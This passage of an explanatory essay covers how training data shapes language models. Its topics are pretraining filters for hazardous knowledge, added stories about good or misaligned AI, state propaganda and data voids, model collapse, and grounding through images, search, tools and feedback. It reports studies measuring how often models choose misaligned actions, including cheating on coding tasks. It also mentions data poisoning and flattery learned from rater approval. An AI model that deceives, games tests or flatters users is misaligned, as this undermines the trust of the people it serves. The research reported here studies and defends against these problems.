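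The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added in post-training. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and hadn't just learned not to output it. They also hadn't inferred it from the remaining biology text, though a much larger model might.

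The filter affects only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. O'Brien has since warned companies not to treat filtering as a robust solution, because attackers can supply the missing text and more capable models will make better use of it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a chatbot rewrite thousands of biology documents to include errors, then mixed these into the last stage of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, without giving them a coherent set of false beliefs.

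In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents and used a small language model to decide what to remove. Filtering lowered the score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Other abilities showed no significant drop. The result agrees with *Deep Ignorance* but is much weaker evidence, because the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge to lose.

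Both teams had to decide how much harmless text they were willing to lose. In the last stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 9.4% of documents, but a closer check by a classifier would have removed only about half of those. Better classifiers can reduce the loss of harmless text, up to a point. In describing GRAM, a newer method for controlling access to dangerous knowledge, Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

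Some companies already filter their training text this way. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. But companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how well the filtering worked.

### Adding stories about AI

Removing text works best for keeping a model from learning precise facts that only a few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it works as well for tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need any particular fact to behave that way. When other researchers removed toxic material from the training text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than ordinary ones.

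Safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people it works for. The web contains a great deal of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that predicts how "an AI assistant" would act might learn from this text that AI assistants do such things. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion weights, whose training text differed only in what it said about AI. One model was trained on an ordinary corpus, and another on the same corpus without most documents about AI or evil machines. For the other two, the researchers added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

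Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned one. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
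| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers asked each question with the actions in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The model trained on stories of bad AI therefore had no real preference for bad behaviour, and its 6-point difference from the ordinary model disappeared on the second set of questions. Each kind of text had only one training run, so a difference that small could also be due to chance. The effect of the good examples was far too large to be chance. It was also larger than the effect of removing text about AI, perhaps because a model that has read nothing about such choices has little basis for making them.

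Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit of the good examples therefore survived post-training, but the harm from the bad examples disappeared, and the model trained on them now did better than the ordinary one. Adding the good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

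OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in the same way on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training, which could have obscured the differences between them.

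On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On more realistic tests, the difference between good and bad examples mostly disappeared. In conversations, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the third, and on one test the copy trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly.

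The comparison between good and bad examples is the most informative, because both copies read the same amount about the same subject. It suggests that the documents changed how the models answered questions resembling the documents much more than how they behaved elsewhere. The OpenAI researchers call the results preliminary. They added the documents only at the end of pretraining, and they used stories, though other kinds of text might work better. Anthropic has proposed an alternative: training a model on documents that explain its intended principles and the reasons for them before showing it example answers.

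### State media

Governments have been adding text to the web for decades, mostly to influence people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

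Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further pretraining Llama 2, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled media's unscripted news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random web pages answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

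The three versions differed only in their text, so this is good evidence that scripted news has an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. The effect would probably be smaller if the same number of documents were scattered through a large Chinese corpus, because here they came at the end of pretraining, in a language the model had hardly seen.

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they picked each language about equally often. The researchers also tested 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a particular language.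 Compared with their answers in English, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries where the press was less free.

These comparisons are consistent with the experiment but can't replace it. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may avoid criticising the government online even where no state article is involved. In the 37-country comparison, the judges were language models from the same companies as the models they judged. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive on its own, and they think the influence has been unintentional so far.

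### The Pravda network

The Pravda network's influence seems deliberate. Its websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and few people appear to read them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to questions about those claims.

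The chatbots could have learned the claims in training or found them through a web search. Reports often confused the two. Meduza (2025) reported in its headline that the network had flooded training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", which means search results. The difference matters because an operator can block a website from a chatbot's searches the same day, but removing the site's influence from the weights may require retraining the model.

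*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study, favours search as the explanation for chatbots repeating Kremlin claims. Researchers put 13 questions based on such claims to four chatbots, several times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Nearly all of these citations came in answers to very specific questions, often about details that only the network's own sites had covered. The researchers call these gaps in reliable coverage data voids. For example, if no reliable source has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a search can return only unreliable ones.

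A citation is good evidence that a chatbot found a page by searching, but a missing citation doesn't show that the chatbot learned the claim in training. The dates are more helpful. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted only 37 of the network's English pages in the whole Common Crawl archive in November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later can't have learned much from those pages, although some companies also run their own crawlers, which may have collected more.

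By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the English pages, so newer models may have learned from them. DFRLab couldn't test this because the large base model it used, Llama 3.1, has a knowledge cutoff in December 2023. It tested older propaganda instead. When given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, Llama continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. Common Crawl saved only empty pages from a group of Chinese sites, because it doesn't run the script that loads their text.

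Models have memorized some propaganda, and in that sense DFRLab is right that training data "has already been compromised". But this doesn't show that models treat the propaganda as true, or that they will repeat it in answer to ordinary questions. DFRLab cites research in which as few as 250 planted documents corrupted a model, but that result may not apply to claims that thousands of other documents contradict. O'Brien and colleagues tried and failed to implant false biology, which is another reason for caution.

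Later tests still suggest that chatbots pick up false claims through search. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI, which tracks disinformation, had chosen topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap between 5% and 70%, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often an ordinary user will see such claims.

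People can also create a data void deliberately. Someone who invents an event and publishes pages about it has the only account of it, at least until a journalist notices. If a crawler collects those pages before they are taken down, a model trained later can learn the false account.

### Text written by AI

The Pravda network and many ordinary websites use AI tools to produce articles, so future corpora will contain more and more text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave a well-known warning about this in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024. They found that models get steadily worse if each one learns only from the output of the one before, and they called this model collapse.

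When each model in a chain is trained on text written by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain village. Even if a model matches that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand documents it writes for the next model will mention the village. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn that the village exists.

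Errors also build up when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose a model estimates the average length of trout in a lake from a batch of real measurements, with an average squared error of E. It then generates an equally large batch of measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns only from those. The second model's average squared error is 2E, because its own error is added to the first model's. For the Gth model, it is G × E.

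The outcome changes if each model learns from all the batches so far, including the real one. The second batch is then only half of the data, so its random error shifts the estimate half as far and adds a quarter of E. The third batch adds a ninth, and so on:

error after G rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit. After 100 rounds, the error is 100E if each batch replaces the last, but only 1.63E if the batches accumulate, even though 1% of the accumulated measurements are real.

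*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues from such results that keeping the original data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the trout example, 100 batches of real measurements would have reduced the error to E/100. The accumulated data is therefore far worse than the same amount of real data, the kind of comparison *Strong Model Collapse* makes, but the error doesn't keep growing. *Position* (2025), which examines the different meanings of "collapse", also rejects the idea that collapse is inevitable unless real data keeps a fixed share of the total.

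Accumulation is closer to what developers do. FineWeb, for example, still includes crawls from before language models could write much of the web. A runaway collapse therefore seems unlikely for developers who keep their old crawls. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists a high enough ratio of real data as one way to keep training stable.

Adding AI-written pages to a corpus can make rare facts harder to learn, even if all the human-written pages are kept. If the added pages double the size of the corpus and none of them mentions a village described on one human-written page, that page makes up half as large a share of the text. A developer who trains on the same number of tokens as before will, on average, show the model that page half as often.

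## What images, search, tools and feedback add

A model can't learn from more text how much lead is in a sample that reached a laboratory this morning. Suppose a calibrated instrument and a text-only model both give an answer of 3.2 mg. If the sample had contained 6.4 mg, only the instrument's answer would have changed.

The model's answer will probably have the right units and avoid impossible amounts, because chemists have long corrected each other's reports. Reynolds distinguishes these inherited corrections from live routes, through which a present fact can change an answer. A model trained on photographs of thermometers has inherited some ability to read one, but it needs a live route, such as a camera pointed at a thermometer, for today's temperature to affect what it says.

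### What a live route needs

A live connection to the facts doesn't guarantee that a system's errors get corrected. Reynolds gives five conditions for correction: the fact has to reach the system, the system has to detect that its answer doesn't match, the check must not repeat the original error, the mismatch has to be specific enough to show what to change, and the answer has to improve in time. Reynolds describes a separate monitor that correctly warns when a thermometer drifts. If the staff ignore every warning, the first four conditions hold but the readings are still wrong.

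Reynolds predicts that each addition to a text-only model will help mainly with tasks that need the route it opens:

| Addition | Should help with | Should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Images, sound, video | recognising things | exact measurements, effects of actions |
| Search | recent or obscure facts that someone recorded | facts nobody recorded |
| Code and other tools | calculation, and whatever the tool measures | choosing the wrong tool, incomplete tests |
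| Human ratings | conversation, and facts the raters check | facts the raters don't check |
| Results of actions | tasks with quick, specific feedback | tasks with late or vague feedback |

These predictions have not been tested yet. Reynolds proposes an experiment with two sets of medical questions, one that guidelines can answer and one that requires a measurement from the patient. Search should mainly help with the first set and a measuring tool with the second. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between the two routes. He accepts that a simpler theory, that systems do better when they have more of the relevant information, could predict the same result. So his scheme is useful for sorting the existing evidence, but that evidence doesn't yet support it over the simpler theory.

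### Whether text is too thin a channel

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and now the founder of a company called AMI, thinks that text carries too little information to teach a machine how the physical world works. In a 2024 interview, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared a typical training corpus with what a four-year-old has seen:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

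child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has received about fifty times as much data. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that by 2026 LeCun put both the child's data and the text used to train a large model at about 10¹⁴ bytes. He gets the child's figure, a tenth of his earlier one, by assuming that each eye has about a million nerve fibres and that each fibre carries about one byte per second. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, had already noted that another estimate for the optic nerve was ten times lower than LeCun's original one. Because the estimates vary this much, an argument that depends on the ratio is weak.

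Speech is a much narrower channel than sight. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* found that 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. They carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and those that carry less are spoken faster. A child who listened to speech during all 16,000 waking hours would receive about 280 million bytes, some 70,000 times less than LeCun's 2024 corpus. The rate of speech limits what one speaker can tell one listener, but it doesn't limit how much a model can learn, because a model reads what millions of people wrote.

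Lex Fridman, the interviewer, replied that language is already compressed. In Xie and Alanwar's example, the word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. Someone who watches a road for an hour and then writes "the bridge is closed" has kept what a driver needs and discarded nearly everything else they saw. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of knowledge, since a camera facing a blank wall can produce a large file.

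LeCun answered that language is only an approximate record, and that people do many things, such as woodworking, by imagining the results of their actions without words. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he accepts that video is redundant but thinks children learn from it how objects move and fall.

Both sides seem right, but about different facts. People write for other people, so they include what is new or useful to a reader and leave out what the reader can already see or do. A model might never learn how far to lean into a bend from ten thousand more books by cyclists, and it would not learn the date of a treaty from any amount of video of bends. Asking which facts people write down is therefore more useful than asking how many bytes the text contains.

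### What models have learned from images and video

A small amount of visual experience can connect words to things, a kind of link that text couldn't supply in the mirror universe. Researchers gave a model still frames from 61 hours of footage, recorded by a camera on one child's head, along with transcripts of what people said nearby. Scientific American reports that the model matched many words with the right images and performed nearly as well as two models trained on far more language data. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the work with separate models for three children and found that word–object links could be learned from each child's recordings.

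Images have been less useful for learning language itself. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits the amount of training text to make models' input more like a child's. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that models trained on text and images did worse on language tests than text-only models, and that reusing the network's layers several times did not reliably narrow the gap.

Video can also show how things respond to actions. Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of video from robots. It uses an approach that LeCun favours, predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, because no model can predict the exact texture of a carpet before the camera reaches it. V-JEPA 2 then controlled robot arms in two laboratories, where it successfully picked up and placed objects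 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object. This is a real addition, because text-trained models were weakest on movement. But recordings that show which action caused which change are scarce. *From Tokens to States* (2026) estimates that there are about 10⁹ samples, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text.

Training on images does not by itself close the gaps that Kamath and colleagues found in captions, such as missing counts and positions. Han and colleagues traced some of the progress on questions about pictures to code and mathematics rather than to pictures.

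### When the picture and the words disagree

Images help a model only if it uses them. Xie and Alanwar tested this by giving six vision-language models two clues to the position of a marker on a ruled line. One was a picture, which they blurred to varying degrees. The other was a sentence saying that the marker lay within an interval, whose width they also varied. In the trials of interest, the two clues disagreed slightly.

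The best response is to rely more on the more reliable clue. For clues with ordinary bell-shaped errors, the best estimate is a weighted average in which

weight on the picture = (1/p²) / (1/p² + 1/s²)

where p and s are the typical errors of the picture and the sentence. If the picture is typically off by 0.05 and the sentence by 0.10, the picture should get a weight of 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. If the picture then suggests 0.60 and the sentence 0.50, the best estimate is 0.58. (For their main comparison, Xie and Alanwar used a different formula, which treats every position in the stated interval as equally likely.)

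All six models adjusted in the right direction, but too little. When the ideal weight on the picture rose by 0.10, the models' weights rose by 0.01 to 0.08. Between 39% and 78% of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. Someone who photographs a gauge and mistypes the reading in the question could easily get the mistyped number back as the answer.

Audio models have a similar weakness. Xie and Alanwar describe a test that gave twelve models recordings in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a male voice saying "being female, I feel empowered". The models' answers matched the words 64% of the time.

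But models sometimes rely on the picture rather than on words. When Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, the same six vision-language models named the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered that rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points.

Models that control robots can ignore their instructions. In one set of simulated scenes, the arrangement of objects had always identified the task during training. When Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction, one model completed the new task at most 1% of the time. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, it did so 97% of the time. A second robot model followed 28% of the changed instructions in the first kind of scene, so the way developers train a model also affects whether it follows instructions.

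Xie and Alanwar think that a model comes to depend on whichever input was enough to predict the right answer in training. They tried to confirm this by painting on every training image a coloured square that identified the task, but the robot model never learned to use it. They suggest that the square was unnecessary because the model could already follow instructions. That is plausible, but the remaining evidence for their explanation comes from comparisons between a few sets of scenes.

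### Search and retrieved documents

Search lets a model look up what people have recorded, including events after its knowledge cutoff and facts that appear too rarely in the corpus for it to recall. Reynolds expects search to help most with exact details such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, because models learn the general style of scientific references better than the details of particular ones. He also cites a 2021 study that found retrieved documents reduced hallucination in conversation.

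Search can fail without any visible sign, because the model still appears to have consulted a source. An out-of-date index returns an old record, and a program that divides documents into passages can cut a record in half. Search programs may also choose a passage because its wording resembles the question, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

Even a perfect search finds only what somebody has published. In a data void, the only published material may be propaganda, and models often accept false passages about events after their cutoffs. A search might find yesterday's measurement of the lead sample in a database, but it can't find today's if nobody has made it.

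### Running code and using tools

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on Java code without ever seeing a program run. Developers now also train models on records of what programs do when they run. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, the Code World Model, whose training included records from Python programs. It predicts a program's output from its code and input. Records of program runs are easy to produce, but the survey notes that they don't help beyond code.

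The Code World Model's prediction still comes from its training. Running the program gives the model new information, because an error message can reveal a mistake in code it has just written, which it can then revise. This correction is limited by what the test covers, so code that passes on ten inputs may still fail on an eleventh.

A second model can act as the checker, but it is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and two checkers each judge 95 of the answers correctly. The first checker accepts five of the wrong answers, so it catches only half the errors. The second catches all ten errors but also rejects five right answers. Although the two are equally accurate, the first would be far less useful in a hospital.

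Reynolds gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent, in which a separate classifier blocks actions it judges destructive or irreversible. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files it was protecting, but nobody measured whether this made its errors more independent of the agent's.

### Human ratings

A rater can bring a new fact into training, for example by looking up a date before choosing between two answers, because her choice then reflects the record she found. But if she chooses the answer she likes better, training makes the model better at pleasing raters, as with the preferred answer about smoothies. Reynolds points out that a flattering model can track something real, people's approval, very accurately. Its developers may have wanted it to track the truth instead.

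Much of the demonstrated effect of ratings is on style. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found the training text did not explain chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" and traced it to human feedback. Other research found that people began using such words more in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Raters' tastes can therefore end up in the text that later models learn from, along with any opinions that reward models pick up.

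Users also correct models during conversations, but unless the system saves the correction somewhere, the next user gets the old error.

### Learning from the results of actions

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They think developers are running out of high-quality human text, and that imitating people can't lead to discoveries that no person has made. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might attribute a physical event to spirits, and an experiment could correct that error where more text from that time would not.

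Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system or heart rate for a health assistant. People can still supply rewards, as long as they are reporting a consequence, such as how a cake tasted. Eating the cake gives them a better basis for judging the recipe than only reading it.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how eight-month-olds in high chairs repeatedly throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall, and how a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. The infants choose what to test and find out at once if their expectation was wrong. A text-only model can read that cups fall and helium balloons rise, but it can't pick the case it is least sure about and try it.

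Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can learn to predict the results of actions in environments made entirely of text. The agent, a language model, might type "open the drawer", and the environment replies with what is inside. They recorded GPT-4o acting in four environments, 40,000 to 70,000 times each, and used existing data for a fifth. They then trained a model with 7 billion weights to predict the replies. The table shows how often the trained model predicted the reply exactly, compared with the best result from seven larger models given at most three examples in the prompt.

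| Environment | Best larger model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 49% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 66% | 79.1% |
| Software tools | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact agreement is a harsh standard for the text adventures and software tools, where different wordings can be equally correct. Even so, records of actions and results clearly let the small model learn things that the larger models couldn't work out from a few examples.

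The shop was harder to imitate because no rule determines what it has in stock. Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks in the imitation shop, then repeated the same actions in the original. For GPT-4o, those actions succeeded only 56% as often as acting in the original directly. The figure rose to nearly 100% when the imitation shop was given real search results to start from, which supplied information the training records couldn't.

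They also found that the range of recorded behaviour limited the trained model's predictions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, does things that GPT-4o would not, and the model predicted the results of those actions badly. In the science environment, replacing 4,000 GPT-4o records with 1,000 from each of four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 49% to 81%.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a rise from 12 to 20 successful tasks out of 195, and among three other agents missing from the records, one improved, one stayed the same and one got worse. The conclusion is still probably right, because it fits the results from networks that were trained on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan and failed after a detour.

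### Proofs, and facts that need observation

Mathematics is the best case for learning from feedback, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. By interacting with a proof checker, it then generated 100 million more, which is more than a person could check in a lifetime.

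The results of 2026 show how far models can now get in such a field, with proofs that no text in any corpus contained. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. OpenAI released that proof the same day, with a version for the proof checker Lean. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology, with the main result proved in Lean,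 according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Retraction Watch also reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a checker is designed to catch. A checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, so people still have to read the statement. These results also don't show how much of the models' ability came from using checkers during training and how much came from the mathematical text they were trained on.

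A proof checker can do all this because the computer already holds everything that determines whether a proof is valid. The axioms and rules of inference don't depend on what is in a laboratory or a cupboard, so the checker accepts the same proofs whether the woman painted her cupboard green or blue. A model therefore can't learn the colour from the checker's feedback, however long it trains.

Software tests have the same limit unless the program reads something from outside, such as a sensor. Experiments in chemistry or medicine can give a model feedback about the world, but they use materials and time, and a drug trial may take years to show whether the model's prediction was right. An AI system that controlled the laboratory's instruments could measure the lead in this morning's sample itself, if someone kept the instruments calibrated.
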